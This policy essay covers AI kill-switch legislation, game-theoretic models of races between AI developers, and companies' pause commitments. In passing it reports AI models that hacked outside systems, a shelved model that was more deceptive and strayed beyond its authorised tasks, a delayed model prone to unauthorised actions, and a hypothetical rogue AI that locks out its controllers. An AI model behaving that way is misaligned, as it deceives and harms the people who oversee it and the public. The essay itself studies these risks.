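The European Commission already has the kind of power that Congress is debating. Under the European Union's AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, if this is needed to enforce the provider's duties. It can also demand safety measures if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the Union as a whole. Before acting, it may open a dialogue with the company and accept binding commitments. A provider that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin to enforce these rules in August 2026.

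A fine of three per cent of turnover grows with the company, which makes it a better deterrent than a fixed sum. The power to order a model stopped covers only the European market, so an American developer could comply by blocking European customers and keep the model running for everyone else. The Act also exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market.

China's 2023 interim measures similarly let regulators order a company to suspend a generative AI service if the company breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the case is serious. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China but exclude research that a company does not offer to the public. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the authorities may also restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident, with the approval of the State Council, China's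 cabinet. Colgan and colleagues found the American powers for forcing a network disconnection unsuitable or untested, so on paper the Chinese government is better equipped to force one.

Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports that Britain decided against such a power in September, when the government rejected calls for an AI kill switch. In the full quotation from the title, the superintelligences would be "created in the US". A country without frontier developers of its own could switch off the data centres on its territory and still face systems running elsewhere. A British switch would be more useful against an agent running on British computers, wherever its developer is based, and such an emergency is more likely than one involving a superintelligence.

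The table compares the main powers as they stood at the beginning of December 2026.

| Power | Status | Who decides | What must happen first | What it can stop | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Used in June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Officials see a national security risk | Foreigners' access to a named model | Lawsuit, but no court has ruled |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | A large company's system that is on offer to others | Petition to the Secretary, then an appeals court |
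| FRONTIER Act | Before the House, revision expected | Secretary of Commerce | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Development, deployment or internal use, for up to 90 days at a time | Hearing, then two levels of court |
| Anthropic's draft | In circulation since at least October | A court, at the government's request | Proof of imminent catastrophic risk | A model | The court decides before the model stops |
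| Data centre moratorium | Unlikely to advance | Congress | Nothing | New and upgraded AI data centres | Ends when Congress passes an AI safety law |
| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission | A breach of duty, or serious concern about a systemic risk | A model's availability in the EU | Court of Justice |
| China's 2023 measures | In force | Chinese regulators | A breach of the rules | Public AI services in mainland China | Administrative appeal |

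### When orders collide

If Congress passed both the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, two cabinet secretaries could claim authority over the same decision. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Homeland Security could reply that its orders under the Kill Switch Act have a different basis because they respond to past incidents. Lawyers might eventually settle the dispute, but a company that received an order would need to know immediately whether it was valid. General Nichols raised the same concern about the custody of atomic bombs in 1948, warning that if two authorities shared one function, nobody might act.

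The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley, would add a third department by having the Energy Department run a programme to evaluate advanced AI. The Defense Department has no role in the Kill Switch Act, though the armed forces want to rely on AI models. The appeals court in the Anthropic case worried about models shutting down during a military operation. An order from the Secretary of Homeland Security could cause such a shutdown, and the Kill Switch Act does not require the Secretary to consult the Pentagon first.

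The exclusivity clause also might not prevent another shutdown like the one in June. The Commerce Department justified that order on export control and national security grounds, and it could do so again without mentioning catastrophic risk. Developers may therefore have to deal with both the new statute and the old improvised powers.

States also want a role. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues list it alongside the federal proposals, which include a Senate bill and another House bill. California matters more than most states because several leading developers have their headquarters there, so its courts could give orders directly to the people who run the models.

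As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. The summary names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The ban would cover the kind of independent oversight Newsom wants. A state kill switch might survive, since the list does not mention shutdown orders and the exclusivity clause binds only federal officials. But a developer would surely argue in court that Congress meant to occupy the whole field, leaving no room for state law.

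Disputes over state law have held up federal legislation before. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden state rules for three years. It came less than a year after Congress rejected a much broader attempt to pause state regulation (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its effect on state laws. Trahan's revised summary of 19 November would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum and says he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter ones.

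Each government's powers mostly cover its own market, so foreign and American powers overlap less than one might expect. The US government could shut down a model at its source, and a British hospital that relied on it would get only as much notice as the developer found practicable. The EU could remove a model from Europe but could not make an American company keep one running there. In an emergency, it is mostly an advantage that several authorities can each order a stop, since one can act if another hesitates. But none of them can order everyone to stop, which general restraint would require.

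### Who should hold the switch?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers want kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. This is a little unfair to the Kill Switch Act, which names an official and lists the incidents, but it is right about when a shutdown would be justified. The phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended" gives the Secretary almost no guidance on when a fault is serious enough for a shutdown, so the decision would depend mostly on proportionality.

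Who holds the power to stop an AI system matters as much as the legal standard for using it. Stan says the catch in the Kill Switch Act is that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. In August a federal judge found that the same administration had retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic. Even someone who trusts the next president more may not trust the one after that, who would also have the power. A rule that lets a Secretary act on a broad definition, with no end date, is dangerous under anyone who wants to punish a company.

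Another objection is that a shutdown could itself cause a disaster. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked its human controllers out of its servers. A legally required kill switch would be of little use in that case. Hospitals or utilities could also fail if a model they relied on were shut down. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and lists switching to a backup system among the possible measures. It does not repeat that requirement for the emergency order.

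Rasser would move the decision from cabinet secretaries to a new agency created by statute. He separates the ability to judge whether a model is dangerous from the legal authority to act on that judgement. The other proposals tend to merge the two, and in June the government had neither in proper form. The new agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release. If a credible, acute threat appeared later, it would have 72 hours for an emergency review. It could then impose a temporary order, and would have to publish or file a written decision within 30 days. An order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and the government would carry the burden of proof throughout.

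The remedies would depend on the problem. A narrow jailbreak might need a repair and some monitoring, while a dangerous ability behind weak safeguards could justify restricting access until the developer fixed the safeguards. Only an acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order. If this scheme had existed in June, the developer would probably have repaired the flaw that Amazon found while Fable 5 stayed on sale.

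Rasser argues that the agency could review a frontier model in 72 hours, even though developers test their own for months, because it would only have to check one specific claim against what it had learned before the release. This is persuasive for jailbreaks, which an expert can try to reproduce, but less so for a model that hides its abilities, because the earlier tests might have missed them too.

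He would protect the agency from political and commercial pressure with fixed, staggered terms for its leaders, public findings, rules against conflicts of interest, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. He wants to build on the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends, but it has completed more than 40 evaluations. However, the Commerce Secretary can remove its leaders at will, and many safety researchers consider it too political to be a credible regulator.

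The agency would make emergency stops fairer and perhaps faster. It would be poorly suited to restraining AI development in general, and Rasser does not propose it for that purpose. He wants American models to spread around the world and argues that a trusted review would make them easier to sell. By contrast, half of American adults said AI development should be paused in a September poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite. The agency would have no authority to order such a pause, because it would check models one at a time and release each one that passed.

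## Why might lever holders who all want restraint still fail to achieve it?

General restraint would require many lever holders to act together. Even if all of them wanted it, each would have to act without being sure what the others would do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can help explain when they would hold back and when they would race.

### How sure must a developer be of its rivals?

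Suppose two AI developers each choose between holding back and racing. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a developer, using illustrative numbers.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The developer holds back | 4 | 0 |
| The developer races | 3 | 2 |

Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Both like mutual restraint best, but a developer that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Holding back is the better choice only if p is above two-thirds. If each developer thinks the other is 60% likely to hold back, both will race and get 2, although both would have preferred to hold back and get 4.

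More rivals make restraint harder. Suppose a developer has four rivals who decide independently, and restraint fails if any of them races. The developer must then be two-thirds sure that all four will hold back, so each must be about 90% likely to do so. A larger penalty for misplaced trust also makes restraint harder. If holding back alone is worth −4 instead of 0, a developer with only one rival must be 86% sure that the rival will hold back.

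Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, so a hunter who doubts that the others will do so goes after a hare alone.

The temptation to race could also be stronger. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing yields 5 rather than 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. No degree of trust is enough, because even a developer certain of its rival's restraint gains more by racing. The developers could escape the dilemma only if something changed the payoffs, such as a fine of more than 1 for racing.

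*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused. If they meant it, they are in a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but a player who doubts the others will cooperate may choose not to. Each could therefore want a pause and still keep going because he doubts that the others will stop.

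### How rivalry erodes safety

Developers can also vary how much they hold back by taking more or fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this that a lot of later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

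A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 minus the team's "enmity" if a rival succeeds. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the safety level is the maximum capability divided by the product of the enmity and the number of teams, up to a limit of 1. They derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's.

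The table applies these formulas with a maximum capability of 1, so a team can gain as much by dropping all precautions as by going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Probability of disaster | Two teams, full enmity | Five teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
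| Every team knows everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams add danger because each team then has less to lose by cutting a precaution. The cut slightly raises a team's chance of winning and hurts the team only in cases where it would have won anyway, which are rarer when there are more rivals. Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger because losing to a rival is then less painful.

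Surprisingly, knowing about capabilities can lead teams to take more risks. A team takes risks to catch up if it knows it is weak, and a leader cuts its precautions to stay ahead if it knows the runner-up is close. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. At full enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 has a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster.

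More teams generally make the race more dangerous, but they can make it slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With a maximum capability of 4 and an enmity of one half, the formulas give a 4.7% risk for two teams and 4.0% for five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners in this case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

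*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the thinking people do. It finds that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts effort from safety to speed. Above a critical number of companies, all of them race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them. Mergers could therefore reduce the danger in some circumstances.

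*Racing to the Precipice* is bleak partly because it assumes that no team can drop out or respond to a rival's actions, and that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. An AI company that thought only about its market might accept the last assumption, but people who expect a disaster to kill them would not.

### Can fear of catastrophe stop a race?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, gives a simple test for whether two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, each country develops AGI at either a steady or an accelerated pace. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which represents the danger. The temptation to accelerate alone is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by how much better it is to come first than second.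 The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this temptation is larger than the shared harm, and mutual restraint is stable if it is smaller.

For example, suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 4, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. The temptation to accelerate is 0.3 times the difference of 6, or 1.8. Two countries that both put the danger above 1.8 could restrain themselves without anyone forcing them to, provided each trusted the other.

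An online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, puts the same idea in terms of probability by comparing building alone, which brings either victory or doom, with nobody building. If doom is as bad as victory is good, mutual restraint is stable only if the probability of doom is above 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

This rule does not include the harm of losing the race to a rival, so the essay correctly concludes that, within its model, fear of losing never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear still raises the level of trust that restraint requires. In the earlier example, a worse penalty for holding back alone raised the threshold from 67% to 86%.

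*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes the opposite, that players race however large the catastrophe is. A shared catastrophe harms a player whoever causes it, so its size doesn't affect any player's decision. In the RAND model, for example, a country whose rival is already accelerating faces the shared harm whatever it does and can change only its chance of coming first. Mutual racing therefore remains stable even when the danger is enormous.

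This depends on whether one side's restraint does any good while the other side races. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that it does, because a cautious state still has some chance of winning, and only the winner's safety level determines whether there is a catastrophe. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow for a catastrophe being worse than losing to even the most hated rival. They assume that a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

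The paper's formulas give thresholds for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the outcome. Both race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state has less reason to take risks when racing may not bring victory.

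When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the laggard races, because the leader has a good chance of winning anyway and the laggard can win only by cutting corners on safety. Trust would not help, because the laggard would race even if it were sure the leader would pause.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see a loss of control as harmful, citing opinion polls, summits and the safety institutes founded since 2023. This is weak evidence of willingness to pause, since founding an institute is a much smaller commitment. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give a stronger reason for states to prefer mutual restraint. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race to build it makes war between great powers more likely, on top of the risk that everyone loses control.

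### What changes when rivals can watch each other?

If developers repeatedly choose whether to race, each can threaten to race if a rival breaks an agreement not to. But the threat works only while the rival still has enough to lose in future rounds. Abraham and colleagues model this by giving AGI some chance of arriving in each round and letting countries earn money from ordinary AI until it does.

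Adding a shared loss of 1 to the earlier numbers makes the single-round game a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country earns 3 a round if both are steady, 2 if both accelerate, and 6 if it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the threat of permanent retaliation keeps both countries steady. If the chance is 50%, each country does better by accelerating. An agreement based on retaliation may therefore be easier to keep early in the period of dependence than near its end.

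Punishment also requires someone to notice the cheating. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies that keep advancing a technology until they stop for good, with every advance risking a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point, though they still take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, they may never stop, in which case disaster is certain.

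Fudenberg and Koh also model companies that each suspect the other would keep racing no matter what. With little trust, the companies always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they could either stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can make things worse when trust is moderate, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and the race continues while both wait.

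In a second model by the same economists, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leading company's AI gets ahead of it. When the danger is low, the companies race. When it is high, they can hold their AI to the pace of safety research, and permanent racing by both is no longer stable. In between, racing and keeping to that pace are both stable.

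Even a small disadvantage from slowing down can keep a race going. In one example, a company with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up, knowing that the rival will race throughout. Slowing down would leave the company only about 1.5% worse off than racing immediately, but that is enough to make it race, even though both companies would prefer to keep pace with safety research together.

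Hidden progress makes restraint harder. If new models stay secret for six months, and a company doing safety research advances half as fast as one that races, a company that secretly races can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased models.

This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge makes races more dangerous. However, the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use what they know to win but not to deter cheating. For developers who deal with each other repeatedly, transparency is probably worth its risks, at least when it quickly reveals who is breaking an agreement.

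People in experiments behave roughly as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants based their choices on what their opponent had just done, and that those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. In a similar game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose safe or unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which the race has a 20% chance of ending each round. Unsafe development always earns a company more within a round but raises its risk of losing everything at the end.

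In that game, only the company that takes the risk can lose its winnings. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of safe and unsafe developers, makes the same assumption. Such games can show how people respond to falling behind, but they are less informative about a catastrophe that would also hit those who were careful.

### One supply chain or several?

Both developers and the suppliers they rely on hold levers. A supplier that a developer cannot replace could stop that developer by refusing to deliver. One such refusal is enough within a single supply chain, but general restraint requires all rival chains to stop.

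Suppose there are four rival chains, each with four lever holders: a chip designer, a chipmaker, a data centre owner and a developer. Suppose also that each holder independently has a 30% chance of refusing to take part. A chain keeps running only if all four of its holders take part, which has a probability of 0.7⁴, or 0.24, so each chain has a 0.76 probability of stopping. The probability that all four chains stop is only 0.76⁴, or 0.33.

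Restraint is more likely if all the chains share a supplier, because that supplier's refusal alone would stop everyone. If one supplier takes the same place in all four chains, the probability rises to 0.43. Real AI supply chains share several suppliers, such as the lithography company ASML.

These figures assume that the holders decide independently. The table shows how much that assumption matters. The first row is the original case, and each other row changes one thing.

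| Assumption | Probability that all four chains stop |
|---|---|
| All sixteen holders decide independently | 0.33 |
| One supplier serves all four chains | 0.43 |
| Holders in the same line of business decide alike | 0.76 |
| All sixteen holders decide alike | 0.30 |
| Once one chain stops, the other holders' chance of refusing falls to 20% | 0.16 |
| Each holder's chance is only 10%, because it leaves the refusing to others | 0.01 |

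Agreement between chains helps a great deal. If all the chipmakers reacted to a warning in the same way, and so did all the data centre owners, the four chains would stop or continue together. Agreement within a chain is less useful, since a single refusal is enough to stop it. That is why restraint is slightly less likely when all sixteen lever holders decide alike than when they decide independently.

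Competition could instead make holders less willing to refuse. When one chain stops, its customers go to the remaining chains, whose holders then have more to lose by refusing. If their willingness fell from 30% to 20%, the chance of general restraint would halve.

The last row reflects a problem familiar from the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone regardless of who pays for them. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) points out that individual contributions can add up in different ways. For a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides. A sea wall around an island, for example, protects people only as well as its lowest stretch. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a cure and one success is enough.

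Stopping a single supply chain is a best-shot problem, because one holder's refusal is enough, while stopping all the rival chains is a weakest-link problem, because every chain must be stopped. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted that people would leave the work to others most often with best-shot goods and least often with weakest-link goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. A chipmaker and a data centre owner who both want a developer to stop may each hope that the other will refuse first and bear the cost. The probability that at least one of four holders stops a chain may therefore be much lower than the figure of 0.76.

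The incentive to contribute to a weakest-link good may not carry over to rival AI developers. An islander who neglects his stretch of the sea wall saves some work but gets flooded with everyone else. A developer that ignores restraint while its rivals practise it shares the danger too, but it can win their customers and take the lead. That extra reward could turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by defecting whatever the others do.

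### The least cautious developer

Restraint can fail even if no developer is trying to beat the others. Suppose five developers care only about the public good, and each has to judge whether a new kind of AI is safe enough to build. If the AI is too dangerous, and each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the probability that at least one of them builds it is 41%. With ten developers, the probability is 65%.

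When any member of a group can act alone and the result affects everyone, the member who most overestimates the value of acting tends to decide for the rest. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the idea to AI development, where the least cautious developer could determine the outcome. Publishing a model's weights is an especially clear case, because nobody can undo it.

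More trust would not solve this problem, because each of the five developers can be honest and still make the mistake. They would do better to compare their evidence before anyone acts. A developer that learns it is the only one that thinks a system is safe has some reason to doubt its judgement.

The curse can also lead to too much restraint. If each of the four holders in a supply chain has an independent 10% chance of seeing a danger that isn't there, the chain has a 34% chance of stopping for no good reason. Being able to stop a chain with one refusal is therefore useful only if the holders have good judgement.

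### When the race is a mistake

A lever holder can also badly misjudge its rivals and race against an opponent that isn't racing. This happened with the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter he had prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Many scientists later joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first.

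In 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a full-scale atomic bomb programme because they expected it to take too long to affect the war and needed the labour and materials for other weapons. The Americans went ahead with their own project at full speed, believing they were in a race with Germany.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission. But when the physicist Joseph Rotblat heard in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, he was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos for that reason. The work continued even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test.

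Americans made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. The air force and the Central Intelligence Agency expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by about 1961. A secret estimate in 1961 put the number at four, while the United States had about forty.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because rival developers publish and sell their models, so their existence is not in doubt. But a developer can still misjudge whether its rivals would stop if it did, and in a stag hunt its choice depends on that belief. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a developer that wrongly expects its rival to race can make that expectation come true. It starts racing, the rival responds by racing too, and each then has good evidence that the other cannot be trusted.

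A developer can also underestimate a rival. After the war, one American estimate was that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. A developer that made the same kind of mistake would hold back alone, which is the worst outcome in the first table. It therefore has good reason to ask for evidence before relying on a rival's promise.

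## Can a company hold back while its rivals carry on?

An AI developer can hold back by keeping a finished model from its customers or by not training new models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed releases over safety concerns. A delay costs money and can protect the public, but it does little to restrain AI development, because the company can still use the unreleased model to help build the next one. Restraining development would require developers to slow or stop training, which they have promised and done much less.

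### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. They called for stronger safeguards as models became more capable. Anthropic wrote, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as a commitment to pause. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments, but many people thought the promise was unconditional.

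Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, explains why. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not arisen yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

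The worry that rivals would carry on if one company held back is reasonable, but it fits badly with what Anthropic's chief executive says about the company's influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that good practices spread through the industry. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in it. If examples are that powerful, a pause by one company might also influence the others, though probably less, since a rival gives up far more by copying a pause than by copying a safety test.

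The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still contains two promises to delay development and deployment. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
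- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if several developers are close together in the race and one of them is careless. A race is most dangerous in that situation, which may well be the situation today. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. But a rival deciding whether to hold back needs to know what Anthropic will do, and it can't infer that from Anthropic's freedom to pause.

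### Crossing a threshold without stopping

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reached its own threshold for automated AI research. The company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible cause of much of the increase. At double the rate, two years of progress would fit into one. If improvements in hardware and methods normally multiplied the effective computing power behind a model by 9 each year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81.

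*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement, which Anthropic made in an amended filing for its stock-market listing. The company based the announcement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

Under the 2023 policy, a company in this position would have had to pause unless it could show that its safeguards were adequate. Under the current one, Anthropic does not have to stop training, but it has to carry out a list of planned precautions, such as monitoring all critical AI development work inside the company. It must also get an outside review of any risk report on highly capable models if it removes important information from the public version.

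Anthropic also decides for itself when it has reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That was almost four months before the announcement. Anthropic had revised the definition on 8 July and acknowledged that the threshold had been difficult to put into practice. A promise to pause at such a threshold would leave a lot of room for argument about whether the company had reached it.

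### What OpenAI and Google promise

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is stricter about development. A model with a "High" capability for causing severe harm needs safeguards before release. A model with a "Critical" capability would also need them during development, and OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

OpenAI can relax these requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions limit how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards in response to one careless company, but they still allow it to lower them somewhat.

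In 2024, Google DeepMind wrote in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework that it might pause development or deployment if a model was about to become dangerous before the safeguards were ready. The February 2025 revision adds that Google's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

| Developer and version | When it promises to hold back | How rivals affect the promise | Who decides |
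|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | With a highly capable model, if it is clearly ahead or all close rivals are demonstrably careful | No promise if a careless rival is close | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases also the board and a trust |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before release at the High level, and during development at the Critical level | May relax its safeguards if a rival releases without comparable ones | Chief executive or a person he appoints, but the board can reverse the decision |
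| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Before general release of a model with a critical capability, until it has an adequate safety case | Adoption may depend on what other developers do | Internal governance bodies |

All three companies have made their promises depend on their competitors in some way. If each relaxes its precautions because another has done so, the least cautious company could set the standard for all of them.

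### Who inside a company can order a halt?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors.

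The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. This lets people outside management veto a decision based on the argument that a company may as well build something dangerous because its rivals will. The check is valuable, but the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, so it could remove the trust's veto.

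Employees can't order a halt, but at least 200 of them see the complete risk reports, and any of them can report a breach of the policy anonymously. They could make it awkward for management to ignore a serious problem.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and, since 2024, has had the authority to delay a release. These powers are of little use if warnings do not reach the people who hold them, or if those people dismiss the warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

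### What have developers held back?

In September, OpenAI took its safety staff's advice and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, which wrote that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

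A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so OpenAI was at most two months behind its original schedule. Meanwhile, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in late October, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Artificial Analysis's November rankings put Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

The episode shows that a leading developer can withhold a product it has already scheduled and still be near the front two months later. But OpenAI gave up only one model and had its successor ready within weeks. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning that summer, after the Hugging Face break-in, restrained its development more. That pause was much easier to justify than one meant to prevent a future harm, because an intrusion had already happened.

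Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company delayed releasing its latest model because, without better safeguards, the model was more likely to take unauthorised actions, such as hacking, or to help criminals. Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

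Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model. This goes further than delaying a release, since staff can't freely use the model to speed up their research. The company will try waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to help train future ones. The wait is short, but it slows development directly. Neither measure stops Anthropic from training new models.

Anthropic also had less to lose from the delay than most developers would have had, because it had released Fable 5.2, the top-ranked public model, only three weeks earlier. The race models of Roussel and colleagues predict that a player with a clear lead has room to be careful. A delay by a company that had just fallen behind would be a better test of whether a company can hold back while its rivals carry on.

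### Should the strongest models stay inside?

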